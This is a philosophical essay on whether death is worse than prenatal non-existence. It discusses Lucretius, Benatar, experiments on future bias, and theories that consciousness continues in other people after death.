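Harman's other solution is that people who wish to die later are wishing for a longer life, while people who wish they had been born earlier usually are not. Someone who would like to have been young in the 1960s normally imagines his whole life moved back, including its end. Rabenberg criticises Harman's argument for this claim but accepts the claim because of what people normally mean by such wishes. The claim justifies the difference between the two attitudes, since a longer life is usually better, and people could easily have this reason for it.

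This solution no longer works if we hold the other end of life fixed, as Rabenberg does in his last puzzle. Suppose a man was born in 1990 and will die in 2070. He could wish for ten extra years at the end or for ten extra years at the start, and both wishes are for a life of ninety years. One might say that he should prefer the years at the end because he would then have more life ahead of him now. Rabenberg tests this by adding another possible life, which is also ninety years long but starts later. With dates filled in, and 2020 as the present, the lives compare like this:

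| Life | Born | Dies | Length in years | Years left in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual life | 1990 | 2070 | 80 | 50 |
| Ten years added at the end | 1990 | 2080 | 90 | 60 |
| Ten years added at the start | 1980 | 2070 | 90 | 50 |
| Starts ten years later, ends twenty years later | 2000 | 2090 | 90 | 70 |

If having more years left in 2020 made it better to wish for the life that ends in 2080 than for the one that starts in 1980, wishing for the life from 2000 to 2090 would be better still. Rabenberg finds this absurd, and it is hard to disagree, since a ninety-year life is not improved by having all of it a decade later.

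Rabenberg concludes that probably nothing justifies the difference in this last case, apart from any attachments we would have lost by being born earlier. His explanation for it is that we can easily imagine adding ten years to the end of a life, but to add them at the start we have to invent another childhood or shift every event earlier. However, difficulty imagining something does not make it unreasonable to want, just as difficulty imagining rain would not be a reason to doubt that it was raining.

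The symmetry argument is about whether it is rational to regret death and prenatal non-existence, but philosophers have left the meaning of "rational" unclear. In *Death, Deprivation, and the Symmetry Problem*, an article in *Ratio*, Ishihara argues that the symmetry problem fails once we make that meaning clear.

Calling a regret rational may mean that it fits how bad the thing was, or that having it does the person some good. A general who thinks every night about a battle he lost forty years ago may be right about how bad it was, but his regret is ruining his life. It may be best for us not to be distressed by either the time before birth or the time after death, even if death is much worse for us than late birth. But to know which attitudes fit the facts, we first have to know whether the two are equally bad. Even with these questions separated, defenders of the deprivation account still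 have to explain why Hilda's missing years after 2015 were worse for her than her missing years before 1990, or accept that they were not.

### Never existing at all

Hilda lived between her two periods of non-existence. Some possible people never live at all, and David Benatar thinks that they are better off than we are. His argument, from *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), starts from four claims about pain and pleasure:

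- The presence of pain is bad.
- The presence of pleasure is good.
- The absence of pain is good, even if nobody exists to enjoy it.
- The absence of pleasure is not bad unless somebody exists who is deprived of it.

The last two claims make up Benatar's asymmetry. He supports it partly by appealing to how we think about people who never existed. Nobody mourns the happy people who might have lived on Mars, but if Martians would have suffered terribly, we may be glad there are none. Nagel made a similar point about the children Beethoven never had.

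Benatar then compares existing with never existing. Someone who exists has pains, which are bad, and pleasures, which are good. If that person had never existed, the absence of the pains would have been good, but the absence of the pleasures would not have been bad, because nobody would have missed them. He concludes that never existing has an advantage over existing and no disadvantage, and is therefore better.

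Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, accepts the asymmetry but denies that it supports this conclusion. The conclusion may not follow, because the absence of pleasure might not be bad and still be worse than a happy life, just as an evening at home may not be bad but can still be worse than going to a wonderful concert. Benatar can answer that the absence of pleasure isn't worse for anyone, since nobody is there, but the same reasoning implies that the absence of pain isn't better for anyone.

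Other philosophers defend a more limited asymmetry, on which a miserable life is worse for a person than never existing, but a happy life is not better. In *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, Nebel tries to explain how this could be true. He starts from a similar asymmetry in the value of early death and uses the idea of goods that are good only under certain conditions. He also answers the objection that his view would make it wrong to have children.

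Benatar does not think his asymmetry makes death good. The absence of pleasure is bad when somebody is deprived of it, as Hilda was when she died and missed pleasures she would have enjoyed. A possible person who never exists is not deprived of anything. Benatar also believes that annihilation is bad in itself. He can therefore say that a life was not worth starting but is still worth continuing.

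In *Better to Return Whence We Came*, Sullivan-Bissett argues that Benatar's asymmetry argument against having children also leads to the view that it is better to stop existing than to go on. Leak reaches the same conclusion while granting that deprivation and annihilation can make death bad. Benatar's second argument against having children is that even the best human lives are very poor. If so, the deprivation account implies that death would be good for most people. Benatar allows that people who think well of their lives make them better, and Leak gives an example in which a person's outlook adds 30 to a future worth −20, raising it to +10. But Leak argues that if lives were as bad as Benatar says, a good outlook would seldom be enough to make a person's future good.

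This is an objection to Benatar's theory, not a judgment about anyone's life. Leak does not defend the claim that human lives are so poor, and most people would say theirs are not. Someone who finds the conclusion unacceptable can take that as a reason to reject the claim.

Benatar's explanation of why death is bad does not answer Lucretius. His asymmetry distinguishes Hilda from people who never exist, but it does not distinguish her early death from her late birth. Although there was nobody to deprive before her birth, and by 2015 there was a woman with interests and plans, Hilda did not exist in 2016 any more than she did in 1989. The woman who lived from 1990 to 2015 lost the later years, and if she could have been born earlier, she also lost the years before 1990.

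## Preferring future experience to past experience

Hilda's family may mourn only the years after 2015 because people generally care more about what is coming than about what is over. In his best-known example of this, from *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit imagines waking up in a hospital where he needs an operation that is safe but extremely painful, because he has to cooperate with the surgeon and so cannot have an anaesthetic. Afterwards, patients take a drug that erases their memory of the last few hours. He cannot remember going to sleep, and the nurse cannot remember whether he is the patient who suffered for ten hours yesterday or the one who will suffer for one hour later today. While the nurse goes to find out, Parfit hopes that he has already suffered for ten hours, and writes that if so, "I shall be greatly relieved."

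His life would then contain nine more hours of agony, but all of it would be in the past. Philosophers call this preference *future bias*. Other things equal, a future-biased person wants pleasures to be in the future and pains to be in the past. A *time-neutral* person in Parfit's position would hope for the shorter operation, whenever it took place.

### An answer to Lucretius

In 1986, Anthony Brueckner and John Martin Fischer used future bias to answer Lucretius. The deprivation account is about losing good things, so they needed a pleasant version of the hospital case. A patient is testing a drug that gives her an hour of intense pleasure and then makes her forget it. She wakes up, and the nurse tells her she either took it yesterday or will take it later today. *The Lucretian Symmetry Argument (Part One)* (Danaher, 2013) reports that Brueckner and Fischer thought it obvious that she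 would prefer to take it today.

On their view, Hilda's death took away future pleasures, which people care about. Her late birth took away only pleasures that would have been in her past by the time she died. *Death's Badness and Time-Relativity* quotes them calling such pleasures "something to which we are indifferent". This reply works even if Hilda could have been born in 1960, because those extra years would have been over by 2015.

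Fred Feldman objected that Lucretius already knew people have this bias and was asking what could justify it. Replying that people care about future pleasures and not past ones only describes the same attitude in more general terms. Similarly, a man who fears moths but not butterflies does not justify his fear by saying that only moths bother him.

An argument from what people care about to what is bad for them also needs a linking premise. Danaher uses the principle that losing something we care about is bad for us. But this principle does not imply that losing something we *don't* care about is harmless. A child who does not care about her teeth is still worse off without them. *Brueckner and Fischer on the Evil of Death* (2011) likewise questions Brueckner and Fischer's conclusion about prenatal non-existence, even granting that people prefer future goods.

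After criticism from Feldman and Jens Johansson, Fischer and Brueckner added a claim about what it is rational to care about. Their reply therefore works only if people are roughly indifferent to past pleasure and that indifference is reasonable. Psychologists can test whether people are indifferent, but experiments alone cannot show that the indifference is reasonable.

### Equal amounts of pleasure and pain

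Preston Greene, Andrew Latham, Kristie Miller and James Norton tested how common the bias is in *Hedonic and Non-Hedonic Bias Toward the Future*. They asked 813 Americans to imagine an astronaut five years into a ten-year voyage. The ship's dispenser serves bland meals every day except one, when it serves the astronaut's favourite meal or, in another version, the most disliked one. The astronaut wakes from a dream about this meal and for a moment cannot remember whether it has been served yet. Participants rated how much they agreed with a statement that they would prefer to learn that it was served yesterday, or that it will be served tomorrow. The researchers converted the answers to a scale on which 4 was neutral and 7 was the most future-biased.

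In other versions, the astronaut would never feel the event. A mayor back home would award the astronaut a prize, or someone would release embarrassing photographs, and no news could reach the ship. Four of the eight versions were about the participant, and four were about an astronaut called Freddie. Each participant read only one version.

Most people wanted the good meal to be in the future and the bad one in the past, both for themselves (an average of 5.76) and for Freddie (4.87). They were about evenly split over the photographs, and most did not prefer the prize to be in the future. When the researchers repeated the four Freddie versions with 353 new people, most again had the same preference about his meals.

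Many philosophers had expected people to be time-neutral about others. Parfit imagined living in exile and hearing that his dying mother faced months of terrible pain, then learning the next day that the pain was already over and she was dead. He thought the change in timing would make no difference to his distress. In a 2008 study by Eugene Caruso and colleagues, people thought they should get 60% more for boring work they had yet to do than for work they had already done, but they recommended the same pay for a random stranger either way. Greene's group suggests that people imagined being Freddie, which is harder to do with a stranger they know nothing about.

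Lee, Hoerl and colleagues (2020) asked about everyday events in *Pain in the Past and Pleasure in the Future*. Participants read, for example, that Annie had a painful injection yesterday and Betty will have one tomorrow, and said which of them they would rather be. All 38 adults in the analysis preferred the pain to be in the past, and 36 of 39 preferred pleasure, such as a free restaurant meal, to be in the future. Most children aged seven and over had the same preferences.

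Four- and five-year-olds did not. In a simpler version with checks on their understanding, they preferred pain to be in the past but tended to prefer pleasure in the past too. One child said of doughnuts, "I would be super-duper happy because I already had them". Older children often mentioned looking forward to things. Looking forward is pleasant, so a patient who hopes the pleasure drug is still to come may partly want to enjoy looking forward to it.

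### When there is more in the past

Choices between equal amounts cannot show that people are indifferent to past pleasure, because someone who values it only slightly less than future pleasure will still choose the future. *On Preferring that Overall, Things are Worse* (Greene, Latham and colleagues, 2021) therefore made the past amount ten times as large. In its scenario, an astronaut either had a special meal ten times, most recently yesterday, or will have it once, tomorrow. Of the 522 participants, the researchers kept the 302 who answered the questions and could say which schedule had more meals.

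When the meal was one they disliked, 62.5% of people preferred having eaten it ten times in the past to eating it once in the future, much as Parfit would have predicted. When it was their favourite meal, 65.7% preferred the ten past meals and only 12.9% preferred the one future meal. People answered similarly for Freddie.

This is a problem for Brueckner and Fischer, because their reply is about pleasure, and most people gave up the future pleasure when there was enough past pleasure. It is also evidence against the philosopher Meghan Sullivan's suggestion that we give no value to past pleasures and pains.

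In *How Much Do We Discount Past Pleasures?*, Greene, Latham and colleagues (2022) conclude that the preference for future pleasure is robust. *Memory, Anticipation, and Future Bias* reports that their participants preferred a future pleasure to a past one twice as great, but not to one ten times as great.

Lee and colleagues found that people gave up the preference sooner. They offered 41 adults a choice between equal amounts of past and future experience, then raised the number of past events to two, four, six, eight and ten. Most of those who had preferred future pleasure switched at two past pleasures, and most people also switched at two when the events were painful. Another 100 adults started with the two-to-one choice, and again the most common response was to give up the preference at once. A minority kept the preference beyond ten.

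| Study | Past pleasure compared with future pleasure | What most people preferred |
|---|---|---|
| *Hedonic and Non-Hedonic Bias Toward the Future* | Equal | Future |
| Lee and colleagues, adults | Equal | Future |
| Lee and colleagues, adults | Twice as much | Past |
| Greene and colleagues, 2022 | Twice as much | Future |
| Greene and colleagues, 2021 | Ten times as much | Past |

The difference at a ratio of two to one may be due to the question. Lee's participants chose whom they would rather be, as if they could pick a past, and they could have counted the pleasure of remembering two good meals.

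Even the results from Greene's group only partly support Brueckner and Fischer. If people prefer a future pleasure to twice as much in the past, but not to ten times as much, they value past pleasure at between a tenth and a half as much as future pleasure. Suppose that being born in 1960 would have given Hilda thirty more good years, worth 8 units each, or 240 in all. At those rates, she lost between 24 and 120 units by being born late, compared with 180 by dying. Even 24 units equals three good future years. The calculation is rough, since it treats most people's answers as if they were one person's. But the bias explains at most why people mind late birth less than early death, and most people do not mind late birth at all.

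### Memory and control

Unlike the patients in Parfit's example, most people remember their pain. *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory* (Shardlow, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which adults compared ten painful events in the past with one in the future. Most hoped for the ten past events if they would never remember them, but there was no clear preference if the memories were about to return.

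Shardlow and colleagues separated pain from the memory of it by comparing two treatments that were either both in the past or both in the future. They asked 325 adults to imagine having a brain disease that has two types. One type requires an hour of intensely painful radiation, which the patient remembers from the next day onwards. The other requires ten hours, which the patient never remembers. Among those who imagined waiting to hear which type they had, 14% hoped for the ten forgotten hours when the treatment was in the future, and 41% did when it was in the past.

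In a second experiment, 89 adults considered only past treatment and could say that they had no preference. Of these, 47% chose the remembered hour, 33% chose the ten forgotten hours, and 20% had no preference. About a quarter of those who chose the forgotten hours, or about 8% of the whole group, would still have chosen them if the treatment had lasted a hundred hours. They came closest to giving past pain no weight. Many others cared about past pain that they would never remember. The experiments were only about pain, so they do not show how people would weigh a forgotten pleasure.

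A small change in method can reverse the preference about pain. In *Why are people so darn past biased?*, Greene's group gave 101 people the original stories about one meal, but let them answer by moving a slider between yesterday and tomorrow. As before, most (67%) wanted the favourite meal to be tomorrow, but 69% wanted the disliked meal to be tomorrow too.

The researchers suggest that the slider made people feel they were deciding when the meal would come. Someone who knows that a bad meal is coming tomorrow can save some of today's bland food and suffer less. These participants may have wanted less unpleasantness in total, without caring when it came. Misreading the slider is a less likely explanation, since it should have affected the answers about the favourite meal too. But the researchers did not ask whether anyone had thought of saving food, and only 49 people read about the disliked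 meal, so their explanation still needs testing.

### Whether the bias is reasonable

Critics such as David Brink and Tom Dougherty argue that future bias is arbitrary, partly because they thought people had it only about their own pleasures and pains. The answers about Freddie undermine that argument. Greene and colleagues propose another argument that the bias is arbitrary. They found that for most people, ten past pleasures outweigh one future pleasure, but ten past pains do not outweigh one future pain. Unless someone can explain this difference, the bias may be just a quirk of our emotions. A defender could answer that the preference is reasonable but people apply it inconsistently, as a teacher might mark essays fairly and exams carelessly.

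The preference for future experience can also be compared with *near bias*, the preference for having good things sooner. *Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time Biases* gives the example of someone who would rather eat a dessert now than tomorrow, all else being equal. Anyone who thinks it unreasonable to care about a day's difference has to explain why it is reasonable to care whether the dessert was yesterday or will be tomorrow.

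Many philosophers think future bias has an evolutionary explanation. Dreading a future injury may have helped our ancestors avoid it, while dreading a past one would have achieved nothing. The same emotions may then have spread to events that nobody can control, such as Parfit's operation. This explanation fits a study by Latham and colleagues in which people were less biased when they believed they could affect the past. It fits less well with the case of the embarrassing photographs. About half of the participants preferred the photographs to have come out in the past, even though the astronaut would never feel anything when they did.

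If this explanation is right, people would have the bias whether or not it was reasonable, so the fact that it is widespread is only weak evidence that it is reasonable. But an attitude is not mistaken just because it evolved. Our dislike of pain presumably evolved too, and pain is bad for us.

Deng (2016) points out in *Response to 'Fear of death and the symmetry argument'* that most people fear their next visit to the dentist but not their previous one, without wondering why. Evolution could explain this even if they have never heard the explanation. Similarly, future bias may help explain why Hilda's family do not mourn her late birth, without providing the justification Lucretius asked for.

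Dougherty also argues that future bias can make cautious people worse off. Suppose a coin toss has decided Anna's medical treatment, but she does not know the result. Heads means four hours of pain on Tuesday and one on Thursday. Tails means three hours on Thursday only. On Monday, a doctor offers her a pill that will shorten Thursday's pain by 29 minutes if the coin landed heads, but lengthen it by 30 minutes if it landed tails. She takes it because the worst outcome is heads, with five hours of pain in total.

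By Wednesday, a drug has made her forget whether Tuesday was painful. She now cares only about Thursday, when tails would mean more pain. So she accepts a second pill, which takes 29 minutes off Thursday's pain if the coin landed tails and adds 30 minutes if it landed heads. Either way, she suffers for one minute more than if she had refused both pills.

This is a good reason for Anna to ignore her bias when she chooses treatments, but not much of a reason for anyone to regret being born late. Nobody chooses when to be born, so minding late birth less than early death cannot lead anyone to make a bad choice about it.

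### Whether time really passes

Future bias might be justified if past and future are different in themselves. On *A-theories* of time, one moment is absolutely present, and events really change from future to present to past. *How A-theoretic Deprivationists Should Respond to Lucretius* (Deng, 2015) uses this idea to develop Brueckner and Fischer's reply. On the resulting view, past and future experiences differ in value because past and future themselves differ. Death would then deprive Hilda of something good, while her late birth would deprive her only of pleasures that would have lost their value by now. Parfit would be right to feel relieved, because past pain would matter less than future pain.

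This would answer Feldman, but many philosophers reject A-theories. They think that past, present and future are equally real, and that "now" works like "here", which picks out a place without making it special. Even if time passes, we still need a reason to think that a pleasure loses value once it is over. One reason might be that a future pleasure will be present, while a past one never will be again. Lucretius could reply that the past one *was* present, and ask why that counts for less.

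The view is also hard to combine with the comparison of whole lives that made Hilda's death look bad. If pleasures lose their value when they are past, her happy childhood was worth nothing by 2015. Had she lived the thirty years she missed, they too would have been worthless by the time she died at 55. Comparing two whole lives means giving each year its full value, however long ago it was, so the years before 1990 must count fully too.

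### Moving a pleasure and adding to a life

The experiments with equal amounts of pleasure change only its timing. A later death adds pleasures that Hilda would otherwise never have had, rather than moving pleasures from her past to her future. She therefore does not need future bias to want to live to 55, because a time-neutral person can also want more good years. But a time-neutral Hilda should be equally pleased by extra years at the start of her life.

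Future bias matters when we compare thirty extra years at the end of a life with thirty at the start. This comparison resembles the choice about meals, since the number of years is the same and only their position changes. But the astronaut has five more years of the voyage ahead in every version of the story, whichever meals people choose, so those who preferred the past meals were not giving up the rest of their lives. At 24, Hilda might choose ten good meals in the past over one in the future, yet refuse to trade her next ten years for a hundred happy years in the past if giving them up meant dying tomorrow.

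The cases also involve memory differently. An hour of pleasure yesterday that the patient has forgotten leaves the patient's life much as it was, but if Hilda had been born earlier, she would have lost most of the life she remembered. Her reaction to an earlier birth would include her feelings about that loss, as well as any preference about when pleasures come.

Parfit's story about his mother has a related complication, which Greene's group points out in a footnote to *Hedonic and Non-Hedonic Bias Toward the Future*. If her suffering is already over, she has also had a shorter life. Someone who would prefer her suffering to be in the future may therefore want her to live longer and not care when the pain happens. The group avoided this problem by using Freddie, who lives equally long in both versions of his story, so their results do not show how people weigh a longer life.

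A closer test would ask people to choose between happy years they have already lived and forgotten and fewer years still to come. If they chose the past years, they would die at once. If most people refused even ten times as many past years, although they accept ten times as many past meals, a general preference for future pleasure would not explain their answer. They would seem to want to go on living, not just to have their pleasures later.

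## The argument that consciousness continues in other people

If people mainly want to go on having experiences, it matters whether experience could continue in some other way after they die. Thomas Clark, who criticised Anthony Burgess for expecting blackness, argued in the same article for The Humanist that we should not expect experience to end when we die. His thesis, which he called *generic subjective continuity*, is that experience continues across deaths and births without a felt gap, though the person does not continue.

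### Clark's four steps

Clark starts with an ordinary night's sleep. A man has a last vague thought, and the next thing he is aware of is the neighbour's dog at six in the morning. He experiences nothing in between, and the length of the interval makes no difference. If a machine stopped all his bodily processes and restarted them a million years later, it would still seem to him that one experience had directly followed the other.

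In the second step, the man changes while he is unconscious. Clark calls him TC (after himself) before the change and TC/mod once he wakes. TC/mod is surprised to find that he likes calf's liver, wonders if he was always this grumpy, and suspects a technician of tampering with his brain. He still recognises himself as TC and still feels no gap.

The changes are much greater in the third step. The man who wakes, TC/rad, does not know TC's family and says he is somebody else, and everyone agrees that TC no longer exists. Clark calls this "death by transformation". He argues that small changes do not create a stretch of nothingness between the last experience and the next, so larger ones should not either. TC never experiences an ending, and TC/rad feels, as TC did, that he has always been here.

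Finally, a careless technician lets the unconscious TC die, and a new conscious being later comes into existence somewhere. Clark acknowledges that TC has no causal connection to this being, but thinks the case is otherwise the same as death by transformation. He concludes that experience would continue without a felt gap even if every conscious creature died and the next one appeared millions of years later in another galaxy.

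Clark sets strict limits on this conclusion. He believes a person is only a fairly stable collection of traits, memories and physical features, all of which death destroys. He tells his readers to look forward to "the subjective sense of always having been present", but adds that they will not be the ones who have it. No "one" survives, he writes, and some people may think this is not even as good as living on in others' memories. He also does not claim that an eternal Subject has everybody's experiences, because he sees no evidence for one.

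### Stewart's successor and Robert's

Clark writes of "countless" sets of characteristics rather than a single successor, and he includes people who are already alive when someone dies. Wayne Stewart's online book *Metaphysics by Default* (1999) proposed more specifically that a dead person's stream of consciousness continues in the next being to become conscious. Stewart called this *existential passage*. In *A Notable Theoretical Convergence*, Clark welcomed the book as an independent discovery of his own idea. He stressed that Stewart also thinks consciousness depends on the brain, so nothing mysterious is "literally carried over between subjects".

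Stewart relied on William James's idea of an unfelt gap. He thought that such a gap occurs when the conditions for it are present, even if one person has the experience before it and another has the experience after it. In his example, a man called Nicos dies. His body can never end the gap that began with his death, but on Stewart's theory, someone else's first experience ends it.

David Robert reviewed the book in *The Existential Passage Hypothesis* (2018) and developed its thesis in a 2024 paper with the same title. He asks us to suppose that Alice, the only conscious being in existence, falls unconscious and later wakes. We would say that her stream of consciousness has continued. Robert thinks we would still say so if brain damage had wiped out her memories and changed her personality. He then asks us to suppose that she dies instead, and that a new person, Fred, is conceived and becomes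 conscious. Like the brain-damaged Alice, Fred has no memories of Alice's life. The only difference is that Fred has a different body, which Robert does not think matters. He argues that a stream without memories or personality is just like any other, so no brain could tell where its stream came from.

Stewart's rule allows four kinds of case:

- In a *single* passage, one person dies and one new being continues that person's stream.
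- In a *merged* passage, several people die before anyone new becomes conscious, and the next new being continues all their streams.
- In a *split* passage, two or more beings first become conscious at exactly the same moment, and each continues the dead person's stream. Stewart thinks such perfect timing is unlikely.
- In a passage *from nothing*, a being becomes conscious without continuing anybody's stream.

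If more beings become conscious than die, and streams of consciousness rarely split, some streams must start without continuing an earlier one. A growing population therefore contains some people whose streams continue someone else's and some whose streams are new, and none of them can tell which kind they have.

Robert thinks Stewart's rule is too narrow. On his *extended* version, after any loss of consciousness, temporary or permanent, a stream passes to the first being who either gains consciousness for the first time or regains it. That being may or may not be the person who lost consciousness.

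### Three deaths, two patients and a baby

To compare the two versions, imagine a world with only six conscious beings. Ann dies at one o'clock, Ben at two and Carla at three. At five, a baby called Dora becomes conscious for the first time. In Stewart's version, Dora continues the streams of all three.

Ed and Fay are surgical patients in the same world. An anaesthetist puts Ed to sleep at noon and Fay at half past twelve, and neither has any experience until waking. Ed wakes at half past one and Fay at half past two. Stewart's rule ignores them, because neither has died and neither is newly conscious. On Robert's, we have to look for the first person to gain or regain consciousness after each loss:

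| Loss of consciousness | Who continues the stream, according to Stewart | Who continues the stream, according to Robert |
|---|---|---|
| Ed, at 12:00 | Ed | Ed |
| Fay, at 12:30 | Fay | Ed |
| Ann, at 1:00 | Dora | Ed |
| Ben, at 2:00 | Dora | Fay |
| Carla, at 3:00 | Dora | Dora |

In Robert's version, Ed wakes with three streams, including Fay's. Fay then wakes with Ben's stream instead of her own. She remembers her own life, worries about her own operation and doesn't know that anything unusual has happened.

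One might object that Fay's stream was reserved for her because she was going to wake up. Robert replies that her waking at half past two would then determine where her stream went an hour earlier, so the effect would come before its cause. Another possible objection is that her brain reserved the stream for her. He answers that her brain preserves her memories and personality, but without them nothing in it would distinguish her stream from anyone else's.

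It is unclear whether Robert's version applies to ordinary sleep. He quotes a medical definition under which sleepers are not unconscious, because a loud noise can wake them. But he defines consciousness as awareness, and a dreamless sleeper has none, so his reasoning should apply to sleepers too. About eight billion people wake each day, or more than 90,000 a second on average. Even if only a small share of them wake from dreamless sleep, somebody else will almost always wake before you do. If his reasoning does apply, nearly everyone who sleeps without dreaming would wake with someone else's stream of consciousness.

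Robert could accept this, since nobody would notice. But if Fay keeps her memories, her character and her body, it is hard to say what she has received from Ben. Stewart can avoid this result because he thinks brain systems maintain a person's subjectivity during sleep. This is a sensible answer for Fay, whose brain still has the capacity for experience. But it suggests that a working brain connects her experiences across the gap, and Ann no longer has one.

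### Whether anything crosses the gap

Ann felt no gap between her last experience and Dora's first. She also felt no gap between her last experience and the first experience of a baker in ancient Rome, and neither did the baker. If feeling no gap were enough for experience to continue in another person, Ann's experience would continue in the baker, who died two thousand years before she was born.

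Michael Shleyfer, one of Clark's correspondents, accepted something like this. Their exchange appears in *Commentary on "Death, Nothingness, and Subjectivity"*, by Shleyfer, Urban and Stewart. Shleyfer argued that one experience can follow another in someone's mind only if memory connects them. Without that connection, he thought Clark could mean either that a dead man's experience continues in some arbitrary creature at an arbitrary time or that it continues in everyone. He found both absurd. He suggested giving up the idea of an order, so that one experiencer would take turns being every conscious creature, including those who lived earlier.

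Stewart replied in 2004 that Shleyfer had confused the order of events with the record of their order. A man whose brain injury prevents him from forming new memories can say "I am seeing people" and later "I am resting". He soon forgets both experiences, but one still came after the other. Stewart is right about this man, but the example does not help with Ann and Dora. Dora's first experience came after Ann's last, but so did everything else that happened that afternoon. The man's two experiences belong to one sequence because the same living brain produced both. Stewart needs something else to connect Ann's experiences to Dora's.

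In his own, more modest reply, Clark agreed that the new subject does not feel that anything has come before. He said the second experience immediately follows the first only in the sense that we can see from outside that there is no subjective gap between the two subjects. But this is also true of Ann and the baker, so Clark's sense of "follow" does not require that anything continue.

The other critic, John Urban, called the thought experiment "a kind of verbal shell game". He objected that Clark treats awareness as something that could move from one individual to another, when it is an aspect of an individual's consciousness. Stewart answered that Clark understands subjectivity as a physical process, not something ethereal. He added that its general features, such as combining information from several senses and experiencing time, are the same in all human beings.

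Stewart fairly defends Clark against the charge of believing in something ghostly. But something can have the same features in everyone without passing from one person to another. Influenza is much the same illness in every patient, but if a man in Oslo recovers and a woman in Lima then catches it from her son, the man's illness has not continued in her.

In a later statement, *Philosophy without the black box*, Stewart points out that his reasoning needs only conditions found in nature, not teleporters or duplicates. He adds that no accepted reasoning shows that the continuity of consciousness stops at "the extremities of life". Avoiding science fiction is an advantage, but if the brain explains why a sleeper's experience resumes, anyone who extends the continuity beyond the brain has to give a reason.

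### The missing body

Clark's third step is persuasive partly because TC and TC/rad share a body. Ryan O'Shea, who presents a video programme about extending human life, accepts that nobody experiences being dead but rejects the rest of the argument. He was responding to the writer Sam Harris, who had presented Clark's idea sympathetically in a podcast.

O'Shea thinks TC does not die in the third step. He compares TC with Phineas Gage, the railway worker whose friends reportedly found him "no longer Gage" after an iron rod destroyed part of his brain in the 1840s. O'Shea argues that the same consciousness would have survived even if the injury had erased all of Gage's memories and changed his whole character. On this view, Clark has described one consciousness changing greatly, followed by a case in which one consciousness ends and another begins.

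This objection fits our reaction to Ruth, who could reasonably dread pain that would come after she lost her memories. If her doctors told her instead that a baby in Peru would be in pain an hour after her death, she might pity the baby and want to help, but few people would expect her to dread the pain as her own.

Clark anticipated part of the objection. The successor in his third step might wake in a distant place long afterwards, and the technicians might have replaced every part of the body, including the brain. Very little would then connect the successor to TC, and Clark did not think that losing this last connection could matter. But O'Shea says that if the technicians put a new brain in TC's skull, the consciousness that wakes is a separate one, not a continuation of the old one. Clark's final comparison therefore depends on a version of the third step in which it is no longer obvious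 that anything continued.

The two ends of a scale may also differ in an important way even if each small change along it seems unimportant. A house still stands after losing one brick, but not after losing all of them. Clark can answer that a self, like a house, is a matter of degree. If so, whether experience has continued for someone may also be a matter of degree, and it may not have continued at all once the body and all causal links are gone.

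Shleyfer also pointed out that TC/rad wakes suddenly with opinions, habits and perhaps false memories, whereas a newborn baby becomes conscious gradually and later remembers none of it. Our sense of having always been here may come from that slow start and our forgetting it, rather than from anything about consciousness itself.

### Which being is next

A gradual start to consciousness is also a difficulty for Stewart's rule, which depends on who becomes conscious *first*. If the capacity for experience develops over weeks, two babies may each go through a period when it is unclear whether they are conscious, and there may be no fact about which was first.

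The difficulty is greater between distant worlds. Robert reports that Stewart thinks distance makes no difference, so a stream could pass from a person on Earth to a creature on a distant planet. The rule then requires an order of events across the universe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Being and Becoming in Modern Physics*, the time between two events is the same for everyone in Newton's physics but not in special relativity. If the events are far enough apart, observers moving differently can disagree about which happened first.

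Suppose two nurses are with Ann when she dies, one standing still and the other walking towards the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away. Their ideas of what is happening there "now" differ by about four days. Suppose also that a creature there first becomes conscious an hour after Ann's death by the standing nurse's reckoning, and before Dora does. By the walking nurse's reckoning, this happened about four days before Ann died. Both reckonings are equally valid under relativity, so there is no fact about whether Ann's stream went to the creature or to Dora.

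Stewart could limit passage to beings that a light signal from Ann's deathbed could reach before they became conscious. All observers would agree that these beings became conscious after she died. But two of them might be so far apart that neither came first in any absolute sense, and it would be odd to rely on the speed of a signal when nothing travels between the people. Stewart could also say that one moment is absolutely present throughout the universe. Robert thinks a stream of consciousness seems to require time that really passes, and time of that kind might supply such a moment. But relativity gives us no way to identify it.

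Clark avoids these problems because he does not name a single successor, but this leaves him open to Shleyfer's objection that a dead man's experience would continue in everyone.

No recipient could discover that a passage had happened. Stewart accepts this, and Robert uses it to argue that we should not expect direct evidence of passages. We can describe two worlds with exactly the same brains, bodies and experiences. In one, Dora continues Ann's stream, and in the other, Dora's stream starts from nothing. Dora feels the same in both, and no scan or memory would show which world she was in. John Hick's survivor would at least remember having died. If nothing is carried over between subjects, it is unclear that these are two different worlds rather than two descriptions of the same one.

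A 2024 article in The Freethinker sums up Clark's idea as "another person will live" when we die, and admits that this sounds obvious. It is obvious if it means only that there will be other people with their own experiences. Clark and Stewart mean more than this, but they have not shown that anything more happens. A reader of the article asked why consciousness would reappear in one new being rather than another, and neither Clark nor Stewart gives a cause.

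### One subject for all experience

The philosophers Daniel Kolak and Arnold Zuboff have a different reason for denying that death ends experience for the person who dies. They believe that all experience belongs to a single subject. Kolak calls this *open individualism*, and Zuboff calls it *universalism*. On their view, Dora's experiences were Ann's all along, so Ann's stream does not have to pass to Dora.

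Zuboff traces the idea to the autumn of 1961, when he was starting high school and became anxious about death. *One Self* (1990) describes a thought experiment he came up with at the time. A scientist has taken out your brain and put it on a table next to an exact duplicate. Electrodes feed both brains the same signals, so both produce the experience of reading this page. The scientist then swaps a quarter of your brain for the matching quarter of the other, so quickly that neither brain's activity changes. You would presumably stay where you are. He swaps the other three quarters one at a time in the same way, and you don't seem to move to the other end of the table at any stage.

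All the matter of your brain is now at the other end, just as if the scientist had swapped the two brains whole. If he had done that, we would have said that you had moved. Zuboff finds it hard to believe that how the swap was done could make such a difference when the results are the same. He concludes that there was only ever one subject, present in both brains. He compares an experience to a novel. A shop with two copies of *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* stocks one novel, with one character called Huck.

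We could reply that history often does make this difference. If two identical umbrellas stand in a hall, which one is yours depends on which one you brought in, even though nobody could tell by looking. Someone who thinks a subject depends on the continuing activity of one brain can say that the gradual swap left each brain's activity where it was, while exchanging whole brains would have moved it.

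Zuboff next argues that one subject can have experiences that are not joined together. In an example he adapts from Parfit, a student can press a button to block the connection between the two halves of her brain. She sends a concert to one half and dull coursework to the other. If a stroke had destroyed either half, she would have had the experience in the remaining half. Zuboff thinks that with both halves working she has both experiences, though each seems to be all she is experiencing. Each is hers because of its *immediacy*, the quality of being directly present to whoever has it. Since all experience has this quality, he concludes that all experience is hers, and everyone else's too.

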